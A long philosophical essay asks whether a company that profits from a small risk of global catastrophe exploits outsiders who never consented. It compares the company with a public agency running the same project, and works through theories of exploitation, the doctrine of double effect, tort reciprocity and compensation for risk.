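Philosophers have paid much more attention to mutually beneficial exploitation than to the harmful kind. Harmful exploitation usually involves force or fraud, and it is clear why those are wrong. It is harder to explain how the trader can wrong the hiker by offering her a deal that she is glad to accept. Most theories of exploitation are therefore about prices, wages and the pressures that lead people to agree to them.

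People exposed to a risk usually haven't agreed to anything. An energy company's project might give a one-in-a-million chance of dying to a herder who lives far from any power line, doesn't buy from the company or work for it, and has never heard of it. Many of the other people exposed are also customers, and the company might exploit them by overcharging, but it could do that just as easily if the project were perfectly safe. The herder's case is therefore a better test of whether exposing people to a risk is itself a way of exploiting them.

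The herder's situation is far from the usual examples of exploitation, which are often discussed in terms of the non-worseness claim. Suppose that A has a right not to deal with B at all, and that a deal between them would benefit both, have B's consent and harm nobody else. The claim is that making the deal cannot then be worse than doing nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that most theorists of exploitation doubt this. Even if it is true, it doesn't justify what the company does, because the herder gets no benefit, has consented to nothing and is one of the outsiders whom a deal must not harm.

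Some definitions of exploitation are broad enough to include the herder. A post from the think tank IEET discusses Steve Wilkinson's definition, on which B exploits A if A gets an unfairly low benefit or bears an unfairly high cost from their interaction, and A's consent is missing or defective. The herder meets both conditions if the risk is unjustified. But the same post contrasts exploitation with assault, using the example of a boss who holds a cook's finger against a hot stove. The cook also bears an unfair cost without consenting, so these conditions don't distinguish exploitation from assault. The missing condition seems to be that an exploiter gains something *from* the victim.

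### Six accounts applied to the company

Allen Buchanan defines exploitation as the "harmful, merely instrumental utilization" of a person or their capacities for one's own advantage or ends. It is unclear whether a risk harms people if the catastrophe never happens. Even if being in danger is bad in itself, the definition also requires the company to use the herder, and it is hard to say what it uses her for. If the definition did apply, it would not favour the agency over the company, because one's own ends can include public ends as well as private profit.

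Alan Wertheimer held that a fair price is the one that informed and unpressured buyers and sellers would agree on in a competitive market. The trader's $1,000 fails this test. The herder sells nothing, so there is no price to compare with the fair one. We could instead compare what she would have charged to accept the risk with what she was paid, but the company and the agency both paid her nothing. A missing payment also doesn't always indicate exploitation, since a vandal who breaks a window without paying for it has not exploited the owner.

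Robert Goodin's account looks more promising. He thinks that exploiting people means "playing for advantage" where it is inappropriate to do so, in violation of a duty to protect the vulnerable. How they became vulnerable does not matter to him. The herder is vulnerable to the company, which could kill her by accident, but the company does not play for advantage against her as the trader does against the hiker. The trader would lose his sale if the hiker had her own water, whereas the company would lose nothing if the herder were immune to the catastrophe.

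Goodin's duty might count more heavily against the agency. States usually claim to protect the people who live in them, and a body that endangers people it has promised to protect also breaks that promise.

*Roemer.* John Roemer's account is structural. He divides a society into two groups and imagines one of them leaving. Applied to workers and capitalists, his account is that the capitalists exploit the workers if:

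1. the workers would be better off in a hypothetically feasible alternative, in which they withdraw from the society;
2. the capitalists would be worse off in that alternative;
3. the capitalists dominate the workers; and
4. the capitalists would also be worse off if they themselves withdrew with what they now own.

Roemer later added the fourth condition to ensure that the exploiters gain at the expense of the exploited. To test for specifically capitalist exploitation, he imagines the workers leaving with an equal share of society's transferable wealth.

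Suppose that everyone except the company's owners left for a second Earth, safe from the catastrophe, with an equal share of the world's wealth. They might well be better off, and the owners would be worse off, with no workers or customers. The result would be much the same if the company made something harmless, such as umbrellas, so the difference comes from unequal ownership rather than danger. To isolate the danger, suppose that only people like the herder leave, and that they take only their own belongings. They are better off because they escape the risk, but the people they leave behind lose nothing, so Roemer's second condition is not met.

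A counterexample from Jon Elster suggests that gaining from other people's presence would not be enough for exploitation anyway. He imagines two groups with equal assets who don't trade. One group is puritan and works hard only because it can see the other, lazy group, which it believes is damned. The lazy group works very little because it wrongly blames the puritans' grim way of life on their long hours. If the groups separated, the lazy one would be better off and the puritans worse off, but the puritans hardly seem to be exploiters. Roemer needs his third condition, dominance, to exclude cases like this, but he admitted that he had no clear account of it.

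For Nicholas Vrousalis, exploitation is domination meant to enrich the dominator. A dominates B by getting B to treat A's power over her as a reason to do something. One of his examples is a man who finds someone in a pit and will help her out only if she pays a million euros or signs a sweatshop contract. The company would do something similar if it threatened to skip a safety test unless the public paid it a subsidy. But it makes no demands of the herder, who goes on working as before.

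Having the power to endanger people who can't refuse may be a kind of domination in itself, as critics might argue. But the charity in the matched cases has that power too and makes no profit, so this kind of domination wouldn't depend on profit.

The last account is Ferguson's. In *Are we all exploiters?* (2020), he argues that A exploits B if A gains unfairly from B and either believes that these gains wrong B or is culpably unaware that they do. He adds the second condition because unfair transactions are very common. For example, how much a morning bus ride is worth to him depends on the weather and his teaching, but the fare stays the same, so on some days he probably gains too much and on others the bus company does. Nobody knows which days are which, and it would be odd to call either of them an exploiter.

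The company's directors could easily meet Ferguson's second condition, since they might know that the risk was unjustified or avoid asking whether it was. His first condition is again hard to meet in the herder's case, because he says that the exploiter gains unfairly *from* the victim.

Dropping the word "from", and saying that people exploit anyone they unfairly endanger while pursuing a gain, would bring back the problem that Ferguson wanted to solve. Someone who drives to work on worn tyres to save money would then be exploiting every pedestrian on the route. The driver wrongs those pedestrians, but if this is exploitation, the word no longer picks out what is distinctive about sweatshops and the sale in the desert.

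### Whether the company uses the people it endangers

Nearly every account has faced the same difficulty. The company would make just as much money if the herder and everyone like her did not exist, so it does not seem to gain from them.

Warren Quinn's distinction between two ways of harming people helps make this objection more precise. He drew it in defending a version of the doctrine of double effect, the view that it is sometimes permissible to cause a harm as a side effect of doing good, even though causing the same harm as a means to that good would be wrong (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Doctrine of Double Effect*). *Revising the Doctrine of Double Effect* (McMahan 1994) explains the distinction. In *direct* agency, someone deliberately involves the victims in something because their involvement serves a purpose, and this harms them. In *indirect* agency, the person either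 does not deliberately involve the victims or involves them in a way that does not contribute to their harm. Quinn thinks direct agency needs a stronger justification.

Quinn also divides direct agency into two kinds. It is *opportunistic* when the agent benefits from the victim's presence, and *eliminative* when the agent wants to remove an obstacle that the victim presents. He regards the opportunistic kind as harder to justify. Suppose that a company has built a reactor near a village:

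- It secretly gives the villagers doses of radiation, to find out how much a worker could survive. This is opportunistic, because it needs people to experiment on.
- It drives the villagers out by force, because it wants their land. This is eliminative, because they are in the way.
- It runs the reactor, knowing that the reactor might leak. This is indirect, because the plan doesn't require anything to happen to the villagers.

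All three acts may be wrong, but only the first looks like exploitation of the villagers. Quinn (1989), in *Actions, intentions, and consequences*, thinks direct agency is offensive because it presumes that the victim is "available for one's purposes". This describes well what people dislike about exploitation, but it fits the energy project poorly, since the directors may never have thought about the herder.

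The size of the risk doesn't change this. One of McMahan's examples uses the same odds as the matched cases. You ask your rich uncle to go out in a storm and roll up your car windows, with a one-in-a-million chance that lightning will kill him. In one version you ignore the risk as negligible, and in the other you send him because you are his heir and hope that he will be struck. McMahan finds the request specially objectionable only in the second version, where the danger itself is useful to you. The company's case is like the first version in that the danger to the herder is of no use to the company.

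Medical research illustrates the difference between using people and merely endangering them. In *Using, Risking, and Consent*, Walen (2020) argues that researchers use their subjects as a means, so they must normally get subjects' consent before imposing a substantial risk on them. Bystanders may face similar risks, but the researchers don't use them, and Walen thinks their consent is more often unnecessary. One can accept this distinction and still doubt that consent is unnecessary when a project endangers 8 billion people.

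The distinction does not always favour companies. *Dominating Risk Impositions* (Maheshwari and Nyholm, 2022) begins with some residents of Chandler, Arizona, who slashed the tyres of Google's self-driving cars and threw rocks at them in 2018 to protest against trials of a driverless taxi service on their streets. If a trial is meant to find out how a car copes with ordinary traffic and pedestrians, the company needs the residents to be there, much as a researcher needs subjects. They can then reasonably complain that it is experimenting on them without their consent. The energy project would resemble these trials only if the company were learning something from the people it exposed.

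### The cost of asking permission

The critic can reply that to take seriously the people it exposes to a risk, a company would have to seek their consent, pay them for bearing the risk or spend more on safety. A company that does none of these saves money at their expense.

Savings can count as gains. In one of Ferguson's cases, a firm opens a shop in a region only because it wants a presence there, but foresees that it will be able to pay the staff unfairly low wages. Ferguson thinks the firm is to blame for the low wages even though they are not its aim. But that firm receives work from its employees and underpays them for it, whereas the herder gives the company nothing that it could underpay for.

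Suppose that the company could make $100 million from its project, and that protecting people like the herder would cost $30 million. Suppose also that $2 would have been a fair price for the hiker's water. The company and the trader then make the following amounts:

| | If the other party did not exist | If it treats the other party fairly | If it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| The trader and the hiker | $0 | $2 | $1,000 |
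| The company and people like the herder | $100 million | $70 million | $100 million |

The trader's $1,000 is more than he would have made if he had treated the hiker fairly or never met her. The company also does better than if it had treated the herder fairly, but no better than if she had never existed. By acting as though she had no say, it avoids a cost that it would have had only because she was there. In Quinn's terms, she is at most an obstacle to the company.

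Philosophers explain how the hiker is worse off by comparing her position with a fair sale. Another pair of McMahan's cases suggests that measuring the company's gain against fair treatment too would miss something. In both cases, a passer-by could save an accident victim by giving first aid, with a one-in-ten-thousand chance of catching a fatal disease. In the first, she decides that the risk is too great and leaves him to die. In the second, the risk does not deter her, but she notices his organ donor card and lets him die so that two of her friends can have transplants. McMahan thinks the first choice is permissible and the second is specially objectionable.

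In the first version, the victim's death only spares the passer-by a danger that she would not have faced without him. In the second, she gets something from him that she could not have had if he weren't there. The company's case may differ from the passer-by's in that she is allowed to avoid the danger and the company is not allowed to avoid its costs. But avoiding a cost does not count as gaining from someone just because it was wrong to avoid it.

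Comparing the company's profits with those it would have made if the herder didn't exist can miss cases where something is taken from her. Someone who steals apples from an orchard would have got the same apples if the owner had never been born, but he has still taken them from her. The critic may say that the company similarly takes some of the herder's safety. But the thief ends up with the apples, whereas nobody gains the safety the herder loses. If the company owed her money for the risk, she has a serious complaint, because it has kept money that should be hers. But that complaint is about an unpaid debt, and a careless driver who refuses to pay for the damage he causes also leaves a debt unpaid without exploiting anyone.

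A harder case for this view is a company that builds its plant beside a poor town because the residents can't afford lawyers. Many people would say that the company exploits the town, even though it would do just as well on empty land. It has at least chosen these people for their weakness, and if it would have treated richer people better, the residents can also complain of discrimination. Using the distinction in the title of Goodin's essay "Exploiting a Situation and Exploiting a Person", one could say that the company exploits the residents' situation but not the residents. Someone who finds that too subtle can accept that choosing victims because they are weak is a form of exploitation. That would still not apply to the matched cases, where the company did not choose whom to expose, because the risk falls on everybody alive.

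Another problem with the reply about avoided costs is that the agency avoids the same costs. It didn't ask the herder, pay her, or spend the $30 million on protecting her either. Its savings went to taxpayers and electricity users rather than to shareholders. If saving money at her expense is exploitation, the agency exploits her too.

### Exploitation by states

People have long accused public bodies of exploitation, even when nobody profits from their projects. The French economists Charles Comte and Jean-Baptiste Say thought that the main exploiters were unproductive classes, who used the state's power to take from productive people through taxes, tariffs and monopolies. Some libertarians still see taxation this way. On the left, Gilabert, in *Exploitation, Solidarity, and Dignity*, includes "state 'socialism' under an authoritarian bureaucracy" among the systems in which those who direct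 the workers extract a surplus from them. Someone who rejects all of these theories can still think that a state exploits prisoners when it works them to death in a mine, even if it spends all the proceeds on schools.

An organisation exploits people when it uses them unfairly for its own purposes or those of the people it serves. The benefit does not have to be money, or go to the people who make the decision. If the hospital exploits its interns, the patients may be the ones who gain. A public laboratory that secretly injected patients with plutonium to learn about its effects would exploit them even if nobody made money from it. A company can also endanger people without using them, and so without exploiting them.

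Some other philosophers, though, give the motive or the relationship more weight than it has in this argument. If exploitation required the exploiter to seek private enrichment, a state agency without that aim could not be guilty of it. The company would then be worse by definition, but we would still need a reason to think that using someone for private enrichment wrongs them more than using them for a public purpose, and the patient with plutonium in her bones might disagree that it does.

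### Exploitation without intent

Several theorists would say that the directors can exploit people without meaning to take advantage of them. Hillel Steiner, for example, denies that exploitation has to be intentional. On his account, A exploits B when an earlier injustice lets A gain more from their interaction, and B gain less, than they otherwise would have. An employer who can pay $2 an hour only because somebody has unjustly deprived the worker of other jobs therefore exploits that worker, whether or not the employer has thought about it.

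This helps to separate exploitation from the objections to the profit motive. If Steiner is right, a company's motives don't settle whether it exploits people, and even a public-spirited company can do so by accident. But his account makes it no easier to count the herder as exploited. It still requires an interaction in which one side gains more and the other less because of an injustice, and the herder isn't part of one.

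Ferguson takes a position in between. He agrees that exploiters need not intend to exploit, since the firm that underpaid its shop staff did not, but he thinks they must either know they are doing it or be at fault for not knowing. He accepts the awkward consequence that a slave owner who had honestly studied the question and found only propaganda, and so was not to blame for his ignorance, would not be exploiting his slaves, though he would still be wronging them. Ferguson thinks such people must have been extremely rare. The directors of a company that employs safety engineers would find it equally hard to claim that they were blamelessly ignorant of the risk.

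In the opposite case, someone seeks a gain and doesn't get one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a sweatshop owner who drives his workers ruthlessly to make a product that turns out to be worthless, and leaves open whether he has exploited them. Most people would probably say that he has, since he used their labour even though he failed to sell the results. This suggests that a company that goes bankrupt could still have exploited its employees, but not that it exploited the herder, whose labour it never had.

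### What exploitation would add

Even if the company does exploit the people it exposes to the risk, that would matter to the comparison with the agency only if exploitation added to the wrong of endangering people without justification.

Wertheimer distinguished the *moral weight* of exploitation, which is how serious a wrong it is, from its *moral force*, which concerns what others, such as the state, may do about it. Both are hard to settle for the trader and the hiker, because she is better off for having met him. They are much easier to settle when exploitation harms people who have not agreed to it, because such harm is already wrong and the state already has grounds to stop it. The exploiter's gain could make the wrong more serious, but we do not need it to explain why the act is wrong.

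It is not obvious that a harm is more serious when the person who causes it gains from it. Suppose two surgeons each remove a healthy kidney from a patient without permission, and one sells the kidney while the other throws it away. The surgeon who sells it has used the patient as a source of spare parts, which seems a distinct insult. But the other surgeon has mutilated someone for nothing, so the patient whose kidney was sold may not have the greater complaint, even though only she was exploited.

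One way to defend the idea that exploitation makes harms worse is to appeal to Quinn's view that a bad intention makes the violation of a right more objectionable. McMahan explains that Quinn applies this view only to acts that would violate a right whatever the intention. It doesn't apply to summoning someone for jury duty, for example, which deliberately restricts her liberty but doesn't violate a right. McMahan disagrees with this limit. He thinks an intention can sometimes make an act objectionable even when the act violates no independent right, as when the heir sends his uncle into the storm. But both Quinn and McMahan are discussing agents who involve their victims on purpose, so neither gives us a reason to think that the company wrongs the herder more than the agency does.

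Ferguson thinks that someone who knows his gains wrong another person has a reason to limit them, and that ignoring this reason is a further wrong, beyond the unfairness of the gains. If that is right, a company that knowingly profits from an unjustified risk could commit two wrongs. But an agency that knows the risk is unjustified also ignores a reason to stop. The company's fault would be greater only if ignoring that reason for private gain were especially bad, which depends on the dispute about motives.

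Calling the project exploitative can also count the same wrong twice. If the company's gain is unfair only because the risk was unjustified, the accusation repeats the original complaint in stronger language. It adds something only if the gain is unfair for another reason. The most obvious candidate is that the owners keep money while people like the herder bear a risk without compensation. That may well be unfair, but it would be unfair even if the company had never used anyone.

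## Who bears the risk and who keeps the gains

Whether or not the company exploits the herder by avoiding costs at her expense, she can complain about how its project divides danger and money. Philosophers and lawyers have developed several ways to judge such a division, some of which give weight to profit while others ignore it.

### The exposed, the beneficiaries and the decision-makers

Sven Ove Hansson thinks an ethical study of a risk should begin with the roles people have in it. In *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)* (2018), he distinguishes the people exposed to a risk, the people who benefit from it and the people who decide about it. One person can have several roles, and a mountaineer climbing alone has all three. The analyst looks for ethically troubling combinations of roles, then weighs the risks and benefits for each individual and examines how the activity distributes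 them. Hansson wants this to supplement the usual study of probabilities and deaths.

A factory owner who lives upwind of his own chimney makes the decisions and gets the benefits without breathing the smoke. The company's owners, however, would die too in a catastrophe that killed everyone. This may reassure the herder that they take the danger seriously, but it doesn't make the division of risk and gain fair, because they chose the gamble and will profit if it goes well, while she only bears the risk.

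The agency's project leaves her in the same role, since officials decide, electricity users benefit, and she is exposed to the risk. Unlike the agency's officials, the company's owners both make the decision and receive a large private gain. Outside the matched cases, that would be a good reason to distrust their estimate of the risk. Douglas et al. (2025), in *Ethical risk for AI*, apply the same roles to AI systems and also ask whether some of the people involved dominate others, which is a question about power rather than gains.

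### Hansson's test

Hansson also has a partial answer to the exemption problem, which is how to decide when the right not to be exposed to risk can be overridden. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, he thinks we may expose someone to a risk if it is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that "works to her advantage". The idea starts from simple exchanges, in which A may endanger B by driving if B may do the same to A. Not everyone drives, so the exchange has to cover different kinds of risks and benefits. The system may also have to compensate for inequalities caused by disease and disability.

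In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick considers whether people who make themselves safer by forbidding an epileptic to drive owe him compensation, since he now has to pay for taxis or a chauffeur. He thinks a principle requiring compensation would need limits, because a manufacturer who wants to use a very risky process is owed nothing by neighbours who stop him. If Nozick is right about the manufacturer, a state that banned the energy project would not owe the company its lost profits.

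Hansson's test applies to a system rather than a single act, so it doesn't give everyone a veto. The herder may lose slightly from the energy project and gain a great deal from a vaccine that somebody else developed under the same rules. But an energy company could then defend almost anything by pointing to the vaccine. A stricter version of the test would require that the herder benefit from the particular rule that lets such projects go ahead. A rule that allows any project with a one-in-a-million risk and a large public benefit might help her, if some of those projects cure diseases or improve harvests where she lives. If none of them ever benefits her, the rule benefits other people at her expense, and the risk fails the test whether companies or agencies run the projects.

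### Risks that people impose on each other

The exchange at the centre of Hansson's test also appears in legal philosophy. According to Nozick, the legal philosopher Charles Fried suggested that people would agree to let one another impose "normal" risks of death because each would gain the freedom to pursue his own ends. Nozick replies that some people bear the risk without gaining that freedom. A child who dies in a road accident never had the chance to drive, and she doesn't benefit when other children grow up and impose the same risk on others.

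Fletcher (1972), in *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory*, based a theory of tort law, the law on when people must pay for injuring others, on reciprocity. In his view, victims have a right to compensation if the risk that injured them was greater than, and different in kind from, the risks they imposed on the injurer. Two aircraft in the same airspace endanger each other about equally, so a collision alone does not make either pilot liable, but a pilot who crashes into a house is liable because houses don't endanger aircraft. Most people have pets, children or friends who are a slight danger to the neighbours, and these risks cancel out, but someone who brings an unruly horse into the city endangers his neighbours more than they endanger him.

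Fletcher's theory does not depend on the social value of the activity. He contrasts it with the view that victims should bear the losses from any risk that does more good than harm overall. In a Minnesota case he discusses, a captain kept his ship tied to someone else's dock during a two-day storm, and the ship did $500 of damage. The court agreed that it would have been foolhardy to put to sea, but still made the shipowner pay.

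The energy project is nonreciprocal, since nothing the herder does could kill the company's owners. But she doesn't endanger the agency's officials either, and who profits from a risk makes no difference in Fletcher's theory. Reciprocity also doesn't seem to be enough to make a risk acceptable. If a hundred countries each ran the energy project, each would endanger the others equally, but the total risk would be about a hundred times as large, and people in every country might prefer that none of them had started.

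Adam Slavny goes further in *Nonreciprocity and the Moral Basis of Liability to Compensate*, where he finds no compelling moral reason to base liability on nonreciprocity. He argues that two other considerations override it, namely how far each party could have avoided the risk and how the activity distributes its benefits. Suppose an air ambulance and a firm selling joyrides fly over the same village equally often. The villagers endanger neither of them, but they have a stronger complaint against the joyrides, because they can call the ambulance when they need it. Both of Slavny's considerations favour the herder, who can't escape the danger and doesn't share the benefits.

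### Making those who benefit pay

If benefits matter, it is natural to think that the people who get them should also bear the costs. Keating (1997), in *The Idea of Fairness in the Law of Enterprise Liability*, defends this principle for large organised activities such as railways and factories, which cause a fairly predictable number of accidents even when everyone is careful. A firm can include the cost of these accidents in its prices, so that its owners and customers share it and the injured don't bear it all.

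Keating's principle doesn't imply that the firm should have stopped. A firm may reasonably impose a risk and still act unreasonably by keeping the gains and leaving others to pay for the injuries that result. Fletcher had objected that spreading losses belongs to distributive justice, which concerns how a society shares things out, and that tort law should only correct what one person has done to another. Keating (2000), in *Distributive and Corrective Justice*, replies that anyone concerned with fairness in tort law should care more about how risky activities divide their burdens and benefits.

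This is the most promising principle so far for a critic of profit, but "those who profit" includes more people than shareholders. Keating quotes a court that would divide the cost of a product's accidents among its makers, its sellers and the buyers who use it. He also cites Nozick's view that the cost of airport noise should fall on airports, airlines and finally passengers. On this principle, the company's customers also owe the herder something, even if they have never thought of themselves as profiting from a danger to her.

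In Keating's main example, a public body had to pay, not a business. In March 1963, a drunken sailor called Lane returned to his US Coast Guard ship, which was being repaired in a floating drydock in Brooklyn. For no apparent reason, he turned wheels controlling the dock's tanks. The tanks flooded, the ship slid off its blocks, and both the ship and the dock partly sank. The court made the government pay the dock's owner. Judge Friendly doubted that this would prevent accidents, since dock owners could more easily have put locks on their valves. But he thought an enterprise must answer for accidents characteristic of its activities, and that damage by drunken sailors was characteristic of keeping a ship in dock. The same principle of fairness applied to the Coast Guard even though it had made no profit.

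Barbara Fried (2012), in *The Limits of a Nonconsequentialist Approach to Torts*, warns against confusing the question of which risks the state should allow with the question of who should bear the cost when they cause harm. An activity may be worth allowing even if the injured get nothing, and paying them doesn't show that it was. By this reasoning, the owners still owe the herder compensation, but that doesn't mean the project should never have gone ahead. Fried also argues that most supposed alternatives to adding up costs and benefits turn out to be versions of it. Hansson's test seems to escape this criticism only if "her advantage" means the herder's own advantage, not an average person's.

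### A project worth $100 billion

How much the owners' share matters depends on how large the risk is. Professional risk analysts usually measure a risk by multiplying the probability of a bad event by how bad it would be, as *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* explains. Suppose that a project has a chance *p* of killing *N* people and that we value each life at *v*. Before the exposed receive any compensation or benefit, the unpaid risk is:

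*p* × *N* × *v*

Let *v* be $1 million, which is only a round number. For 8 billion people and a one-in-a-million risk, the unpaid risk is:

1/1,000,000 × 8,000,000,000 × $1,000,000 = $8 billion

This is $1 per person. If the risk is 1%, the total is $80 trillion, or $10,000 per person. Suppose the project is worth $100 billion, and the owners keep 10% and the public gets the rest.

| | Risk of one in a million | Risk of 1% |
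|---|---|---|
| Unpaid risk per person | $1 | $10,000 |
| Average public benefit per person | $11.25 | $11.25 |
| Average result for the public | gain of $10.25 | loss of $9,988.75 |
| The same if the owners gave up their share | gain of $11.50 | loss of $9,987.50 |

At the low risk, the people exposed gain on average. But if a billion of them, like the herder, receive none of the gains, each still bears $1 of uncompensated risk, or $1 billion in total. The owners could compensate them with a tenth of their profits. The other 7 billion people could also do it for about 14 cents each, and together they receive nine times as much of the gains as the owners. The herder can reasonably complain that nobody has compensated her, but the owners are not the only people who could have done so.

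At the high risk, a 1% chance of death, almost everyone has a serious complaint, and the owners' profits have very little to do with it. Their $10 billion is one eight-thousandth of the value of the uncompensated risk. Dividing it among everyone exposed would give each person $1.25, which would hardly lessen their complaint.

For an intermediate range of risks, profit determines whether the public gains. The public's $90 billion outweighs a risk of up to 11.25 in a million, and the full $100 billion would outweigh a risk of up to 12.5 in a million. Between these two figures, the project does more good than harm in total, but the public loses on average because the owners keep part of the gains. This range is narrow, but it would be wider if the owners kept more. If they kept half the gains, it would start at 6.25 in a million.

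These results depend on the value we assign to a life. If we used $10 million instead, the one-in-a-million risk would cost $80 billion and the public would come out only slightly ahead. The payment a person would want for accepting a risk may also rise faster than the risk. Someone who would accept $1 for a one-in-a-million chance of death might refuse $10,000 for a 1% chance, and would almost certainly refuse $1 million for certain death.

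The formula also doesn't distinguish between a large risk to a few people and a small risk to many. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares a 90% chance of killing one person with a 1% chance of killing each of a hundred people. The expected number of deaths is 0.9 in the first case and 1 in the second, so the first is better under the formula, even though it puts one person in extreme danger. Many people would think it fairer to spread the risk. The energy project spreads its risk equally, so the unfairness in the matched cases comes from how it divides the benefits.

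### How much the owners would have to pay

Paying the herder $1 may still not be enough. Nozick distinguishes *full* compensation, which is just enough to leave someone no worse off, from *market* compensation, which is what she would have got by negotiating beforehand. If the company had to buy permission from everyone at the same price, it could pay up to $1.25 each before its $10 billion ran out, and people would accept anything above $1. If it imposes the risk without asking and pays everyone $1, it keeps the whole $2 billion that they could have bargained over. Nozick says there is no accepted theory of where in such a range a fair price lies, but he sees no reason why one side should get everything.

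Here the size of the profit does affect what the company owes. If the owners kept half the gains, they could pay each person up to $6.25, and $1 would look much less generous. So the herder may have a complaint against a very profitable company that she would not have against one that barely covered its costs. The agency has no profit to bargain over, but it could charge its customers a little more and share the proceeds with her. If it doesn't, the customers keep the gains she might have bargained for.

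Nozick thinks compensation has other limits. If someone tells you that he may break your arm next month and will pay you $2,000 if he does, you will probably spend the month in fear, even if the money would fully make up for the injury. Paying only the people whose arms get broken leaves everyone else uncompensated for their fear. A one-in-a-million risk might frighten nobody, but a 1% chance that everyone will die would presumably frighten many people, and the formula leaves out their fear.

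### When nobody is left to compensate

Nozick considers three policies towards a risky activity. A society could ban it, allow it if those responsible compensate anyone they harm, or allow it if they compensate everyone they expose. Compensating only the people harmed is much easier to organise, but it's hard to see how to compensate the dead. Nozick suggests that people could sell their right to compensation while they are alive. If the company promised $1 million to the estate of anyone it killed, the herder could sell her claim to an investor for up to $1 and spend the money now.

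This scheme might work for an ordinary accident, but it fails for extinction. The investor would die in the same catastrophe as the herder, and so would the company's owners and anyone who could make them pay. The company's promise of compensation would therefore be worthless, and nobody would buy the claim. Keating's principle similarly fails because no customers would be left to share the cost.

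A smaller catastrophe could also cost more than any company could pay, even without a legal cap on its liability. If a company owed $1 million for each death, killing 100 million people would leave it owing $100 trillion. Nozick asks how people can be free to impose risks that they couldn't pay for, and why others should bear the cost of that freedom. But he also worries about banning everything that people can't insure, since many such activities will never hurt anyone.

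The remaining option is to pay everyone in advance. The company could try to give each person $1, though finding the herder and delivering her dollar might cost more than $1. But $1 is also the wrong price, because it was set for a small risk to her own life, on the assumption that her children and everyone else would survive. Extinction would kill them too, and prevent the births of all the people who would otherwise have lived later. Multiplying the value of one life by *N*, the 8 billion people alive now, leaves out these further losses.

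Nozick points out that if some harms can't be compensated, a rule that lets people cause harm only if they compensate the victims would in effect forbid those harms. So a fairer division of the company's profits can't make a risk of extinction acceptable, and the project would need some other justification.

### How much innovators keep

Some economists would say that the company's owners are unlikely to keep as much as 10%. William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that innovators keep only about 2% of the value they create. *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy* (Nordhaus, 2005) again estimates that profits from innovation in the American economy outside farming are a minuscule fraction of the benefit to society. Most of the value goes to the people who buy better or cheaper products, so it may be a mistake to think of a risky project as something that companies do to the public for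 their own gain.

If the owners of the energy project kept 2%, they would get $2 billion and the public would get $98 billion, or $12.25 each. This weakens the complaint that the owners take too much. But Nordhaus's figure is an average, and a company that alone knew how to produce very cheap energy might keep far more. A smaller profit would also make it harder for the owners to compensate people for the risk. Out of $10 billion, they could have given everyone $1 and kept $2 billion. If they made only $2 billion, giving everyone 25 cents would leave them with nothing.

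The more important reply is that an average benefit doesn't help people who get none of it. A person who has a painful operation to avoid worse pain later gets the benefit herself, but the herder would bear the risk for strangers' benefit. In *Principles of risk imposition and the priority of avoiding harm*, Keating objects to treating a society's choices like one person's choices when a risk devastates some people's lives and others profit from it. The herder might answer Nordhaus that it makes little difference to her whether shareholders or electricity users get the other 98%.

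Keating also thinks avoiding serious harm should take priority over providing benefits. Death or severe injury is bad for people whatever they want from life, whereas most benefits help only people with particular aims. In his example, an elite tennis player needs extraordinary hand-eye coordination, but a law professor would have little use for it. Similarly, cheap electricity doesn't help someone who lives far from any power line.

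Some American safety laws reflect this priority by requiring firms to reduce serious risks as far as is *feasible*, meaning as far as they can without threatening the activity's long-term viability. Under such a rule, high profits would count against the company if it could still afford more safety measures. It might need some profit to attract investors, but it could spend the rest making the project safer. An agency that sold its electricity very cheaply would be in a similar position, because it could raise its prices and spend the extra money on safety.

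### Whether the complaint is about profit

Suppose the company makes its $10 billion and then burns the money. The owners are no richer than the agency's officials, but the herder still bears $1 of risk and gets nothing in return. If she objected only to the owners' profit, burning the money would resolve her complaint. It seems more likely that she would be annoyed that they burned money they could have given her.

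Now suppose that everyone alive owns an equal share of the company. It still maximizes profit, but pays each person a dividend of $1.25. At a risk of one in a million, this more than covers the herder's $1, whereas the agency, which seeks no profit, pays her nothing. On this measure, the company treats her better. In the original case, private profit was unfair to her because other people owned the company. A state can leave her out of the gains just as easily, for example by putting a dangerous reactor in a poor province and sending all the electricity to the capital. The people living downwind of Trinity, the first atomic test, had a complaint about who bore the risk even though the test had no shareholders.

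A critic could say that the company's project is still more unequal, since it makes a few people very rich and the agency's doesn't. This matters if people can fairly object to how much others gain from a risk, as well as to what they themselves lose. Villagers who each give a day's unpaid work to mend a flood wall may feel cheated when they learn that most of the benefit went to one landowner. But the landowner would have gained just as much if the village council had organised the work. State projects also enrich contractors and people who own land in the right place, so this inequality is a reason to look at who gains from any project, whether a company or the state runs it.

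A state can often correct an unfair division of gains by taxing the winners, including the owners of private companies. If the state took $8 billion of the owners' $10 billion and managed to give everyone $1, it would remove most of the herder's complaint about a one-in-a-million risk of an ordinary disaster, and the company would still make a profit. If the risk were 1%, sharing out all $10 billion would give each person only $1.25, which is $9,998.75 less than the price of the risk.

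## Public purpose and public authority

Taxing the owners might get the herder some money, but she would still have had no say in whether the project went ahead. A defender of the agency could reply that it at least works for the public and belongs to a state with the standing to make such decisions. These are separate claims, because an aim can be public no matter who pursues it, and an official can use public authority for a private purpose. The vaccine maker had a public aim even though its directors wanted only money. A mayor who has the city seize someone's garden for his brother's hotel is using public authority for a private purpose.

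### Requiring a public benefit

Medical researchers need a public purpose before they may put people at risk. American judges set out this rule in the Nuremberg Code of 1947, after trying Nazi doctors for experiments on prisoners. Under the Code, an experiment must promise results that would benefit society and that nobody could get another way. Its risks must not exceed the humanitarian importance of the problem it is meant to solve. These conditions apply even when the subject consents.

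In *What Makes Clinical Research Ethical?* (2000), Ezekiel Emanuel, David Wendler and Christine Grady list seven requirements for ethical research, starting with social or scientific value. They require it because research uses limited resources and because exposing people to harm for nothing of value would exploit them.

Alan Wertheimer doubted both reasons in *The Social Value Requirement Reconsidered* (2015). The point about resources has little bearing on trials that companies fund. And it is hard to see how volunteers who give informed consent and receive fair pay are exploited if the results are worthless. Stunt performers, too, take risks for films that nobody needs. But Wertheimer's doubts depend on the volunteers' consent. The herder never volunteered and nobody paid her, so justifying the risk to her depends more on the public benefit.

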